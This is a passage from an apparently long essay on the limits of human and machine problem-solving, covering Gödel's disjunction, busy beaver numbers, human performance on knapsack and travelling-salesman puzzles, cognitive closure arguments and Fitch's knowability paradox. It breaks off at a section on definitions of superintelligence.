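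They take this to show that mind and machine differ, but in their 2024 paper they stress that the difference need not favour the mind. No one has ruled out a machine that proves arithmetical statements no human could ever establish. If there is such a machine, no human could know that it is consistent. Raatikainen thinks it quite plausible that there are consistent systems too complex for people to understand, and that one of them proves everything people could ever prove and perhaps much more. So even if someone showed that the mind is not a machine, some machine might still be better at mathematics.

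### Doubts about the disjunction itself

Koellner thinks idealising the human mind already involves an unjustified step, though he grants it for the sake of argument. He compares joining this debate to entering Kafka's castle, where you accept an implausible scenario and everything then proceeds rationally.

Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, argues more bluntly that the mathematical core of the disjunction is trivial. Any definite set of arithmetical statements either differs from the set of arithmetical truths or cannot be generated by a formal system, because no formal system generates exactly those truths. Applying this to people requires assuming that "everything an idealised human could prove" is a definite set, and Avron sees no reason to think it is.

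He has several reasons for doubt. Mathematicians disagree about which axioms are evident, and some reject methods of proof that others use every day. Evidence in mathematics comes in degrees, so somebody must decide how much is enough. People also depend on their culture, and Avron thinks that even an immortal Archimedes, working alone, might never have found Gödel's theorems. People also change over time, much as in Copeland's multi-machine picture. If you learn tomorrow that your mathematical abilities today match a certain formal system, you can work out its Gödel sentence and know something you couldn't have known today. Avron complains that both camps compare the mind with a machine that never learns.

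Feferman, George Boolos, Stewart Shapiro and Timothy Williamson have made related criticisms, and Williamson calls Gödel's talk of "the human mind" dangerously misleading.

Avron gives the example of predicativists, mathematicians whom a formal system may match exactly. They accept only a cautious part of mathematics, which treats infinity as always growing and never complete. In the 1960s Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently described formal systems that, they claimed, prove exactly the arithmetical statements a predicativist can be certain of. Feferman held that a predicativist can prove each of these statements but can't see that the whole collection is correct. If he was right, a predicativist can't say which machine she is, although other people can. Avron, a predicativist himself, writes that he isn't insulted, but finds it hard to accept that he is equivalent to a Turing machine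 while Lucas and Penrose are not.

These criticisms are persuasive against the idea that mathematics alone could establish something about "the human mind". They don't help Lucas, whose argument, like Gödel's, needed K to be definite. If you fix a precise standard of proof, the disjunction holds for that standard. It seems that a machine matches the predicativist's standard and that some truths lie beyond it, but nobody knows whether the same is true of more generous standards.

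### Busy beavers and the search for the next axiom

The busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 (Quanta Magazine, 2025), provides a concrete series of questions to try this on. Every Turing machine with n rules, usually called states, is started on a blank tape. Some run forever. Of those that stop, the one that runs longest is the busy beaver, and BB(n) is the number of steps it takes.

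If you knew BB(n), you could tell whether any machine with n states halts. You would run it for BB(n) steps, and if it was still going, it would never stop. Since no program solves the halting problem, no program can compute BB(n) for every n. But each value is a whole number, and people can try to find it.

BB(2) is 6. The last value anyone has proved is BB(5), which is 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) proves it by analysing 181,385,789 machines, and a computer has checked the proof. *Analysing Busy Beaver Machines (Or How to Find Ossified Ocelots)* (2026) gives 4,098 for the same case because it counts symbols left on the tape instead of steps. The first unsettled case is BB(6). Researchers have found a six-state machine that stops after leaving a number of symbols on its tape that is more than 18,000 digits long. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research bulletin,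 *TMBR* (2026), reported in February that the list of undecided six-state machines had shrunk a great deal, but some were left.

Small machines can encode hard mathematics. A machine with only 25 states can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew BB(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running the machine for that many steps, though this would take impractically long.

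For larger machines, even the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians officially develop almost all of mathematics, aren't enough to prove the value of BB(n). BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes a machine that goes through every possible proof from these axioms and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If set theory is consistent, the machine runs forever. If set theory could prove the value of BB(n), where n is the number of states in this machine, it could also prove that the machine is still running after that many steps and so never stops. It would then prove its own consistency, which a consistent set theory can't do.

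The first such machine, in 2016, had 7,910 states. The record was down to 432 by August 2025 and fell four more times in October 2026, three times with help from AI models. The smallest known machine, which Vladimir Reshetnikov found on 21 October 2026, has 215 states, and a computer has checked that it works. So the standard axioms settle BB(5) but, if they are consistent, cannot settle BB(215). No one knows where between the two they first fail, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured that it is no later than BB(20).

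People can respond by adopting a new axiom. Gödel explained that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but a stronger system can, a still stronger system can prove the consistency of that one, and so on. He concluded that these consistency statements are not absolutely unsolvable. But each new system has its own machine whose behavior it can't settle. For set theory with an added axiom about certain enormous infinite sets, one such machine has 493 states. Raatikainen also points out that we become less confident that these systems are consistent as they get stronger. Hardly anyone doubts the consistency of Peano arithmetic, but for some of the strongest systems, the best evidence may be that they seem to avoid the known paradoxes and that nobody has found a contradiction yet.

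So can people always find the next axiom? Suppose an idealised human can, so that for every n he eventually comes to know an axiom that settles BB(n). Then no machine matches him. A machine that printed everything he could prove would sooner or later print the value of BB(n) for each n, and no machine can do that. Now suppose instead that at some n he gets stuck forever. Then there is a true statement giving the value of BB(n), and he can never prove it, so the question is absolutely unsolvable. (He might still surpass every machine in other ways, since both halves of the disjunction can be true.)

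These are the two halves of Gödel's disjunction. Someone who says that people differ from machines because they will always think of a new axiom has assumed the answer. A program that adds axioms according to a fixed plan, and never adds a false one, must get stuck at some n. To avoid getting stuck too, people would have to keep choosing correct axioms forever, in a way that no program could imitate. Nobody has shown whether they can. Mathematicians are currently stuck at n = 6, and they don't know whether they need a new axiom or just more time.

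## From 1955: what real people can solve with limited time and memory

Unlike the idealised human, who has unlimited time and forgets nothing, real people have only minutes or years to work on a problem and can keep only a few things in mind at once. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that theorists often equate people with unrestricted Turing machines, although a realistic model of human calculation is much more restricted. A relative standard of superintelligence compares machines with real people, so it depends on how well real people solve hard problems.

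### Good enough instead of best

In 1955 the American social scientist Herbert Simon objected to how economists described decisions. In their models, a person knows all the options, works out where each would lead, and picks the best. Simon thought that nobody has the information or the computing power to do this, and that a theory of choice should start from the limits people actually have. This idea became known as *bounded rationality*.

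He also described a method that works within those limits, which he later called *satisficing*, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". Someone who satisfices sets a standard, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it. If you are looking for a flat, you might decide on two bedrooms within half an hour of work and take the first one you can afford, without seeing every flat in the city. If nothing turns up for weeks, you lower your standard.

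Simon's argument was about people. It left open whether a fast enough machine could find the best option every time.

### Packing a bag

A trader has a bag that holds 10 kilograms, and four things she could sell:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 6 kg | $30 | $5.00 |
| Vase | 5 kg | $20 | $4.00 |
| Radio | 5 kg | $19 | $3.80 |
| Books | 3 kg | $8 | $2.67 |

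Which of them should she pack to make the bag as valuable as possible? This is a knapsack problem. An obvious rule is to start with whatever has the highest value per kilogram. The clock goes in first, which leaves room for 4 kilograms. The vase and the radio don't fit, but the books do, so the bag is worth $38.

To find out whether she can do better, she can check every combination. Each item is either in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and seven of them are too heavy. The best of the other nine is the vase with the radio, which weighs exactly 10 kilograms and is worth $39. She missed it when she followed the rule because she put the clock in first and never took it out.

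Each extra item doubles the number of combinations, so n items have 2ⁿ:

| Items | Combinations | At one per second | At a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 34 years | 1 second |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years | 40 trillion years |

Doubling the speed of the computer lets it deal with just one more item in the same time.

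You can avoid checking every combination by filling in a table of the best value for each weight limit, first with only the clock available, then with the clock and the vase, and so on. You only have to compare earlier entries to work out each new one. With 100 items, a limit of 1,000 kilograms and weights in whole kilograms, the table has about 100,000 entries, and a laptop can fill it in almost at once. This method, called dynamic programming, becomes impractical when the numbers get long. If the weight limit has 30 digits, no computer could store the table.

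### What NP-completeness added

In the satisfiability problem, you get a formula built from simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", and have to determine whether some choice of true and false for the statements makes the whole formula true. The school method is to write out a truth table, but each extra statement doubles the number of rows (Szymanik and Verbrugge, 2018, *Tractability and the computational mind*). In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and its solutions are quick to check. In 1972 Richard Karp proved the same for many other problems, including the travelling salesman problem.

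If computer scientists are right that these problems have no fast method, then on large enough worst cases every known kind of machine must, like people, settle for a "good enough" answer or take an impractically long time.

NP-completeness also concerns yes/no questions, such as whether the trader can pack goods worth at least $39. You can prove that she can by pointing to the vase and the radio. To prove that $39 is the *best* she can do, you have to rule out every packing worth more. Nobody knows a way to do this that is always quick for large knapsacks, so someone can have the best answer without knowing it.

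### Twenty people and eight knapsacks

All this mathematics is about machines. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* calls it "basically an open empirical question" whether it also applies to people, since nobody has a formal description of how the brain computes.

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 volunteers eight knapsack puzzles on a computer, each with 10 to 12 items. The screen showed the running totals of weight and value. The volunteers had two attempts at each puzzle and up to four minutes per attempt.

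The volunteers found the best combination in 37.4% of attempts, whereas random trial and error would have found it in about 10%. But on average their answers were worth 97.4% of the best possible value (the same as the trader's $38 out of $39), compared with 85.3% for a bag filled at random. The experimenters paid the volunteers according to the value they packed, so they had little reason to look for the last 1% or 2%. They might have found the best combination more often if they had been paid only for finding it.

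People solved the easiest puzzle in 74% of attempts and the hardest in less than 3%. Murawski and Bossaerts measured difficulty by how many items you must choose correctly before you can find the rest with the value-per-kilogram rule. For the trader this number is one. If she starts with the vase and then follows the rule, she skips the clock, which no longer fits, and adds the radio. The higher the number, the less often people found the best combination, both in this experiment and in an earlier one with 124 people and the same eight puzzles.

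Limited memory also made the task harder. People often swapped items they had just added but rarely removed a wrong item they had added early on. Of those who found the best combination on their first attempt, 31.2% missed it on their second, which suggests that most of them didn't realise they had found it.

Murawski and Bossaerts think their results count against satisficing as well as against the economists' perfect chooser. People kept searching long after they had stopped making gains, but they nearly always gave up before the time ran out. A satisficer with a modest standard would have stopped sooner, and one with an impossible standard would have used all four minutes. However, Simon allowed for standards that fall when a search goes badly. Someone who starts with too high a standard, finds nothing better for a minute and then settles would behave much like these volunteers.

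### The hardest questions are near the edge

You can't calculate the difficulty measure in that experiment until you have solved the puzzle. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested a measure that doesn't require solving the puzzle first.

The trader can easily tell that she can pack goods worth at least $20, because the vase alone is enough. $70 is clearly too much, because she would need all four items, which weigh 19 kilograms. The hard questions are about values near the most she can pack, such as $39 or $40. Computer scientists have found the same pattern in large collections of random puzzles. The answer is nearly always yes when the requirements are very loose and nearly always no when they are very tight. Algorithms take longest on the puzzles in between, where either answer is about equally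 likely.

Franco and colleagues gave people two kinds of yes/no puzzle and compared the results with those of their 2021 knapsack experiment. In the travelling-salesman puzzles, people had to say whether there was a tour of 20 cities no longer than a given length. In the logic puzzles, which were satisfiability problems presented with light bulbs and switches, they had to say whether all the bulbs could be on at once.

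| Puzzle | Size | Puzzles per person | Time for each | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 20 cities | 72 | up to 40 seconds | 85% |
| Logic | 5 variables | 64 | up to 110 seconds | 87% |
| Knapsack (2021) | 6 items | 72 | 25 seconds | 83% |

In all three problems, people did worse on puzzles near the edge. Their odds of being right were about an eighth of their odds on other puzzles for the travelling salesman, a fifth for logic and a quarter for knapsacks. They did worse even though they spent around 5 seconds longer on the travelling-salesman puzzles near the edge and 16 seconds longer on the logic ones.

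So the same property makes these puzzles hard for people and for algorithms, even though one kind involves looking at a map, another logic and the third arithmetic. This is some evidence that people have no special way around computational difficulty. We can learn very little about the limits of human ability from the scores of about 85%, though, because the researchers chose the sizes and time limits of the new puzzles so that people would find them neither too easy nor too hard.

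### Drawing a short tour

People are very good at the travelling salesman problem when they can see the cities as dots on a screen. In experiments in the 1990s with 10 and 20 dots, people's tours were close to the best known ones, and on average shorter than more than 99.9% of random tours. *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* reports tests with 10 to 120 dots, in which the time people took grew roughly in proportion to the number of dots, even though the number of possible tours grows far faster.

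People often seem to solve the travelling salesperson problem by breaking it into smaller puzzles and joining up the answers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025), people divided dots into clusters and also drew tours through the same dots. On 52% of trials, the tour followed the person's own clusters perfectly. On the rest, it departed from them somewhere, so this can't be the whole explanation.

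People can also improve their tours with repeated attempts. Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, let 28 people try 28 puzzles as often as they liked, and showed them the length of each of the 6,441 tours they drew. Their last attempts were better than their first, and when they changed a tour they tended to keep the stretches that belonged to the shortest possible tour, without being told which these were. On one puzzle, a typical participant found the shortest tour on the 16th attempt, while a simple program that makes random changes needed about 1,600 steps. That comparison favors people, because they can try out tours in their heads before drawing one, and much better programs exist. After many attempts, people also got worse at telling good stretches from bad.

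Acuña and Parada say the results are good partly because really hard cases are rare. If all the dots lie on a circle, for example, the shortest tour goes round it. Computer scientists have proved that the problem stays manageable as long as few dots lie inside the outer boundary, however many lie on it. In the 1990s experiments, puzzles with more inside dots were also harder for people. But *Planning Your Route* mentions later work by Vickers and colleagues in which people did worse when more dots lay on the boundary, so it is not clear that the same tours are hard for people and algorithms.

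### Must the mind's methods be fast?

If the usual conjecture is right, no method whose time grows in proportion to the number of dots can find the shortest tour every time. So people who draw tours at that rate must be solving an easier problem, such as finding a fairly short tour.

In *Tractable Cognition*, the cognitive scientist van Rooij (2003) examined the tractable cognition thesis, which says that the mind can compute only what the brain's limited time and memory allow. On this view, a theory is wrong if it implies that people solve an intractable problem every time they recognise a face or understand a sentence. A common version of the thesis says that the number of steps in a computation may grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

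One objection is that this version rules out too much. The general forms of visual search and logical reasoning are NP-complete, yet people search scenes and reason every day. In 2008 van Rooij proposed a looser version, which allows computing time to grow explosively as long as the growth depends on something that stays small in practice. Szymanik and Verbrugge give the example of a long formula that contains only three different statements. Its truth table has eight rows however long the formula is, so a person could check it.

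Critics also say that complexity theory is irrelevant to people because real inputs are small. Szymanik and Verbrugge reply that the inputs people may face have no fixed size limit, just as there is no longest English sentence. That is a good reason not to build a size limit into a theory of the mind, but the critics' objection is reasonable when the question is what people can actually do. The logic puzzles of Franco and colleagues, for example, had five variables, so trying every combination of values meant checking only 32 cases.

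Many psychologists would say that the mind uses shortcuts, or heuristics, which are fast and usually right. van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, object that a shortcut doesn't explain how people solve the intractable problem, because it doesn't solve it. It solves a different problem, and the theory should say which. Nor can a fast shortcut for an NP-hard problem fail on just a handful of inputs. If it did, you could list the right answers to those inputs in a table, and the shortcut plus the table would be a fast method that never fails, contrary to the conjecture. So there must be infinitely many failures. (For some problems, even getting close to the best answer every time is intractable.)

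This seems right as a point about theories, but it doesn't mean that people will often fail, because infinitely many failures can all involve puzzles that nobody ever meets.

Others reply that people only behave *as if* they solved the hard problem. Perhaps people make good choices without calculating them, just as birds fly without solving the equations of aerodynamics. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) respond in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* that the difficulty remains even if the calculation is unconscious, because an NP-hard problem has no fast method, conscious or not. Claims that nature does better, such as that soap bubbles quickly solve an NP-hard problem about networks, have not held up. Evolution might have worked out the answers in advance for a few fixed situations, but people understand sentences that nobody has ever said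 before. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that appeals to evolution only move the problem, because evolution would then have had to solve something intractable.

The thesis is plausible, but neither it nor the hardness theorems establish how large a puzzle a person can solve. The thesis concerns the kind of method the mind can use, and the theorems describe how the computation needed for the worst cases grows as puzzles get bigger. Most people miss the best combination in a 12-item knapsack puzzle, which has only 4,096 combinations, yet a 100-item puzzle is trivial if everything fits in the bag. Researchers have to test people to find out where they start to fail.

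### Paper, computers and other people

One such test measured how many variables people can think about at once. Fertiliser might help on clay but not on sand, and this difference might appear only in wet years. To understand the fertiliser's effect, you then have to consider soil and rain together. In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of relationships like this. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that four is about the limit. Yampolskiy similarly argues that limited memory and attention can prevent people from understanding even relatively easy concepts.

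But that is a limit on what someone can hold in mind at once, and people can write things down. A farmer can record the results for each combination of soil, weather and crop, and look at them one by one. Murawski and Bossaerts suggest similar aids for knapsack problems, such as a dynamic-programming table, a list of items ranked by value per kilogram, or a rule that makes people reconsider their early choices. Each replaces something that people are bad at remembering or calculating. Stimulants seem less promising. *Not so smart?*, which used the same eight knapsacks, found that "smart" drugs make people try harder but reduce the quality of their effort.

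Computers help far more. An ordinary phone can check all 4,096 combinations of 12 items in less time than a person takes to read the labels. In 1986 researchers found the shortest tour of 2,392 cities in 27 hours of computing, and others have since solved larger problems. These results required better mathematics as well as fast machines, because no computer could have checked every tour.

Cooperation helps because people search in different places. Each of Murawski and Bossaerts's 20 volunteers looked at only 3.6% of the possible packings on average, but together they covered 42.1%, and for every puzzle at least one person found the best packing quickly. A group can easily pick out the most valuable packing that any member has found, even if it can't prove that nothing better exists. In *Wisdom of the Crowds in Traveling Salesman Problems*, a method that merged many people's tours into one,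 without using the positions of the cities, did better on average than even the best individual.

However, each extra item in a knapsack puzzle doubles the number of combinations, so a million people sharing them out could handle only about 20 more items than one person could in the same time. A better method can help much more, as Turing's rule for the sliding puzzle does. So whether a program beats people depends on the help those people have. A program that always finds the best packing of 12 items does better than every volunteer in Murawski and Bossaerts's experiment, but no better than a volunteer with a laptop.

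## From 1975: whether some questions are closed to human minds

Cognitive closure would be a much more serious limit than failing to find an answer. Someone who misses the best way to pack a bag can understand it as soon as she is shown. But if a question is closed to human minds, nobody can understand the answer, however much time, paper and help they have, because people can't form the ideas it requires. Gödel's absolutely unsolvable questions are different, because people can at least understand what a "yes" or a "no" would mean.

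### Chomsky's mysteries

In 1975 the American linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which are within the reach of human minds, from mysteries, which are not. (He doesn't use "problem" to mean an infinite family of questions.) Whether something is a mystery depends on the kind of creature trying to work it out. Suppose the way out of a maze is to turn right at the second, third, fifth and seventh junctions, and so on through the prime numbers. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, says that rats can't run mazes like this, no matter how much training they get, because they lack the concept of a prime number. The maze is a mystery for rats but an easy problem for people.

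His argument that people have mysteries too goes roughly like this:

1. The human mind is a biological system, and it grows from a genetic endowment like the rest of the body.
2. An endowment that lets a creature develop in one way rules out other ways. What enables us to grow arms and legs prevents us from growing wings.
3. So whatever makes people good at finding some explanations puts others out of their reach.
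4. Some truths about the world may need explanations that we can't reach, and those are mysteries for us.

In the second of his Dewey Lectures, Chomsky (2014) supports step 3 with an idea from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce held that the mind considers only a narrow range of "admissible hypotheses", and that it could not find correct theories otherwise. Endlessly many hypotheses fit any set of observations, so a scientist who took them all seriously would make no progress. Chomsky adds that the same restriction may prevent us from even asking some of the right questions.

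Chomsky calls this view a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The philosopher Owen Flanagan gave it the less flattering name "new mysterianism". It does seem a truism that human minds have limits of some kind, but not that some true explanations lie beyond them. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) complains that people who don't specify how our genes constrain science often conclude without justification that parts of the world are closed to us.

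### Fodor's argument about every mind

In 1983 the American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a more general argument that doesn't depend on biology. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, describe it along these lines:

1. Every finite mind has some structure of its own.
2. That structure limits the kinds of representation the mind can use.
3. So for every such mind, there are thoughts it can't think.

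Fodor dismissed the idea of a mind without such limits as "just incoherent". If he was right, no superintelligence could meet an absolute standard, because its own structure would limit it too. It might still think many thoughts that we can't.

But a definite structure doesn't always leave something out. Ordinary Roman numerals stop at 3,999, because writing 4,000 requires a new symbol. Our numerals have a definite structure too, ten digits and a rule about their positions, but they can express every whole number. Fodor could reply that whole numbers are all alike, whereas nobody has shown that everything worth understanding can be expressed in one system. That is a reasonable reply, but it leaves open whether human thought is more like Roman numerals or ours.

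### McGinn on the brain and consciousness

The British philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), argues that one particular question is closed to us, namely how the brain produces consciousness. He defines a kind of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. His argument is as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains why brains are conscious. The alternative would be a miracle.
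2. Introspection can't reveal P. If you look inward you find a pain, but not how the pain depends on your brain.
3. Observing the brain can't reveal P either. The senses present things laid out in space, and no spatial arrangement would make it clear why there is an experience.
4. Nobody can infer P from what they observe in the brain, because physical observations only ever call for physical explanations, and these don't need to bring in consciousness.
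5. People have no other way to form a concept of P.
6. So P is closed to us.

McGinn also argues that even if we could explain human consciousness, a general theory of consciousness would still be beyond us. Such a theory would have to explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes. To understand that explanation, you would have to know what the experience is like, and McGinn thinks you can't know this without having had it.

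McGinn also describes a simpler kind of mind that can only form ideas by copying what it perceives. Such a mind could notice that a gas in a sealed container exerts more pressure when it gets hotter, and could wonder why, but it would never think of molecules. It would always find the gas mysterious, even though there is nothing strange about gases. McGinn thinks we are in the same position with consciousness, and that its explanation is probably quite simple.

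Steps 4 and 5 of McGinn's argument are open to doubt. He considers what people could learn from introspection and then what they could infer from observing the brain. But a scientist can use both at once, and look for a theory that explains the observations together with people's reports of their experiences. McGinn might answer that such a theory would only establish which brain states go with which experiences, leaving the link between them as puzzling as before. He may be right, but his argument about physical observations doesn't show it, because the scientist also has the reports to explain.

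McGinn says that greater general intelligence would not solve the problem by itself. Our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and still fail to solve it if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. He leaves open whether any possible mind could solve it. One candidate is a mind that thinks about brains and experiences the way we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. This makes step 5 look weaker, since people already think this way in mathematics.

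### Notebooks, colleagues and metaphors

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that anyone who states a question and declares it unanswerable has raised "a topic of investigation", and that the investigation might well prove them wrong. McGinn's gas example answers this well, because the simpler mind can ask about the gas and investigate it forever without getting any closer to molecules. Dennett's objection also doesn't apply to questions that we can't ask.

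Boudry and colleagues object that arguments for closure usually concern a single unaided brain. People can't see ultraviolet light, but instruments can detect it. Nobody can model the climate in their head, but computers can do the calculations. Probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, although the scientific community does.

They also imagine alien anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that humans would never understand curved space-time, because their brains had evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects. Human biology has changed little since then, yet physicists now understand curved space-time well enough for satellite navigation to depend on it.

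Their objection relies on a distinction between representing an answer and grasping it intuitively. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) had drawn this distinction in slightly different terms. Mathematicians can work out that a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, but probably none of them can picture one. Similarly, physicists can use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions that they find very hard to make sense of. Boudry and colleagues accuse McGinn of claiming that we can't find the correct theory of consciousness, while offering evidence only that we find the subject baffling. This is fair to some of what McGinn wrote, but not to the argument above, which concludes that we can't form the necessary concept at all.

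Intuition can also improve. People once found it absurd that the earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill people. Metaphors help, and people can build new ones on old ones. Isaac Newton explained how a planet orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later compared the atom to the solar system. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect any limit to be more like a swamp than a wall, where each step takes more effort but none is impossible.

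Defenders of closure can argue that notebooks and colleagues add memory and labour but no new kinds of concept, just as a thousand rats are no better at prime numbers than one. Everyone who works on consciousness has the same two sources, perception and introspection, so McGinn's argument applies to the whole team if it applies to anyone. The best response is that some tools change which concepts people can form. Mathematics seems to have done this in quantum mechanics, since nobody arrived at the theory's abstract states by imagining smaller versions of ordinary objects.

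Chomsky would also deny that representing an answer is enough. In the 17th century, scientists wanted to understand how one body could act on another across empty space. Newton supplied a law of gravity that worked, but he thought such action "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe in it. According to Chomsky, later physicists gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. On this account, gravity is still a mystery that we have got used to. Boudry and colleagues reply that if something can be a mystery even when we have an excellent scientific theory of it, calling consciousness a mystery is much less interesting.

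Boudry and colleagues also ask defenders of closure to show that no combination of tools, including future ones, would help, though it is hard to see how anyone could. But failing to show this wouldn't make the optimists right, and Boudry and colleagues accept that some areas may never be understood. The success of science isn't such strong evidence for optimism either. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn (2014) describes science as the name we give to whatever lies within our cognitive scope. If so, its record of success leaves out any questions beyond that scope.

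### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Boudry and colleagues. He claims people are "universal explainers", who can understand whatever can be explained. According to Chomsky, Deutsch thinks potential progress has been "unbounded" since the Enlightenment, when science turned to seeking the best explanations.

The comparison with computers makes this less extravagant than it sounds. An adding machine can't play chess, however long you give it, but a universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like the adding machine and people like the universal computer. One could turn this into an argument for Deutsch's claim:

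1. Whatever a mind does when it understands an explanation is a computation.
2. A person with enough time, pencils and paper can carry out any computation.
3. So a person can understand any explanation that any mind can.

But a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Someone could work through a chess program by hand, one instruction at a time, and find brilliant moves without knowing why they were good. A defender of Deutsch might reply that this person just needs to learn to run the right program in her head instead of on paper. That reply assumes human brains can learn every such program, which is what the two sides disagree about.

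Chomsky's general argument would be that a mind without limits would have no structure and so could not achieve anything. A universal computer is a partial counterexample, because it has a definite structure and can still run any program. However, unbounded progress doesn't guarantee that people will eventually understand everything, just as counting through the even numbers forever would never reach 7.

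### Fitch's argument about what you will never know

A short proof shows that almost everyone has some truth they can't know, whether or not closure is real. The American logician Frederic Fitch published it in 1963. He got it from an anonymous referee's report of 1945, which scholars discovered in 2005 was written by Alonzo Church. McGinn and W. D. Hart rediscovered the result in 1976. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), the usual version concerns what anybody ever knows, but the proof also works for what one person knows.

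Suppose Ann has a jar containing 212 coins and never finds out how many there are. Then this sentence is true: "There are 212 coins in the jar, and Ann never knows it." Could Ann know that the sentence is true?

1. Suppose she does.
2. If you know that two things are both true, you know each of them. So Ann knows that there are 212 coins.
3. She also knows the other half of the sentence. Whatever anyone knows is true, so she never knows that there are 212 coins.
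4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so Ann can't know the sentence.

Her brother Ben can know it, if he counted the coins and knows that Ann never learns the result. The same argument works for any truth that a person or machine never knows. So for every mind that isn't omniscient, there is a truth it cannot know, though another mind might. By the same reasoning, if there are truths that nobody ever knows, some truths are impossible for anyone to know.

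The argument assumes very little. The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected one of its assumptions, that knowing two things together always means knowing each, but others have found versions that don't need it. Dorothy Edgington instead proposed that if Ann had counted the coins, she might have known about the actual situation, in which she didn't count them. Timothy Williamson objected that it is unclear how someone in a merely possible situation could think about ours in particular.

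Critics also disagree about how much the result matters. Williamson regards it as an embarrassment for philosophers who say that every truth is knowable, but no threat to common sense. Jonathan Kvanvig finds it more troubling, because it seems to erase the difference between saying that every truth *can* be known and that every truth *is* known. Neil Tennant accepts that we can't know sentences like the one about Ann, but thinks the interesting question is whether anything is unknowable because of its subject matter rather than its logical form.

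Tennant's point seems right about closure. Ann understands jars and coins, and nothing about her mind prevented her from counting. Fitch's argument therefore doesn't support McGinn, and it doesn't count against Deutsch either, because he is talking about explanations. The argument is a problem for anyone who says that a superintelligence must be able to know every truth, since only a machine that already knew everything could do that. If Ben knows how many coins are in the jar, and also knows that the machine never finds out, he knows a truth that the machine can't know, but this doesn't make him smarter than the machine.

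### A different mind or a faster one

If closure is true, another mind could understand things that ours cannot. Unless the link between brain and consciousness is closed to every possible mind, another mind might find it as easy as we find prime numbers, while we remained in the position of the rats. But if McGinn is right, that mind would have to form concepts differently from us, and a faster version of a human mind would be as stuck as we are.

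If Deutsch is right, another mind could surpass ours only in speed, memory and reliability, but that could still be an enormous advantage. A machine might find in a week an explanation that would take a person a million years, which puts it out of the person's reach in practice, though not in principle. So a machine could far exceed real people whether or not some questions are closed to human minds. Even Chomsky allows that some ideas may only be too remote for us to reach in practice, which is hard to distinguish from being deep in the swamp that Boudry and colleagues describe.

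Evidence can't easily decide between the two views. Long failure to answer a question isn't enough to show that it is closed to us, and McGinn calls such failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". History is also hard to interpret. The 17th-century philosopher John Locke thought that a true science of matter was beyond us. McGinn says it looks today as if Locke was wrong, whereas Chomsky thinks that physicists only lowered their aims. A good explanation of consciousness would refute McGinn's particular claim, but Chomsky and Fodor could still say that something else was closed to us. And no number of successes would prove Deutsch right, because there could still be a question we can't answer.

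A better test would need another mind that had an explanation we lacked and tried to teach it to us. It could first show that the explanation worked, for example by making predictions that people could check. People would then study it with as much time, equipment and teaching as they wanted. If Deutsch is right, they should gradually learn to apply it to new cases on their own. If the explanation is closed to us, extra time and help should make no difference, just as extra training doesn't help the rats.

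The length of the explanation would matter, because people might fail to learn a billion pages for lack of time. If they failed to learn a short explanation that other minds found easy, even after decades of teaching, that would be much stronger evidence that the question was closed to them. A defender of Deutsch could still blame the teachers, but this would become less plausible with every new teaching method that failed.

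Quantum mechanics is the closest thing to such a test so far, although people had to teach it to themselves. Training seems to help. Boudry and colleagues say that beginners can do little more than trust the mathematics, while experts often know what sort of result to expect before doing the detailed calculation.

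## From 1965: how superintelligence and the singularity have been defined

None of the best-known definitions of superintelligence requires it to be able to answer every question. The argument that unsolvable problems rule out superintelligence depends on that requirement. Most of the definitions compare machines with people, but they differ on which people and which tasks, and some don't specify how far ahead the machine must be.

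### Good's ultraintelligent machine

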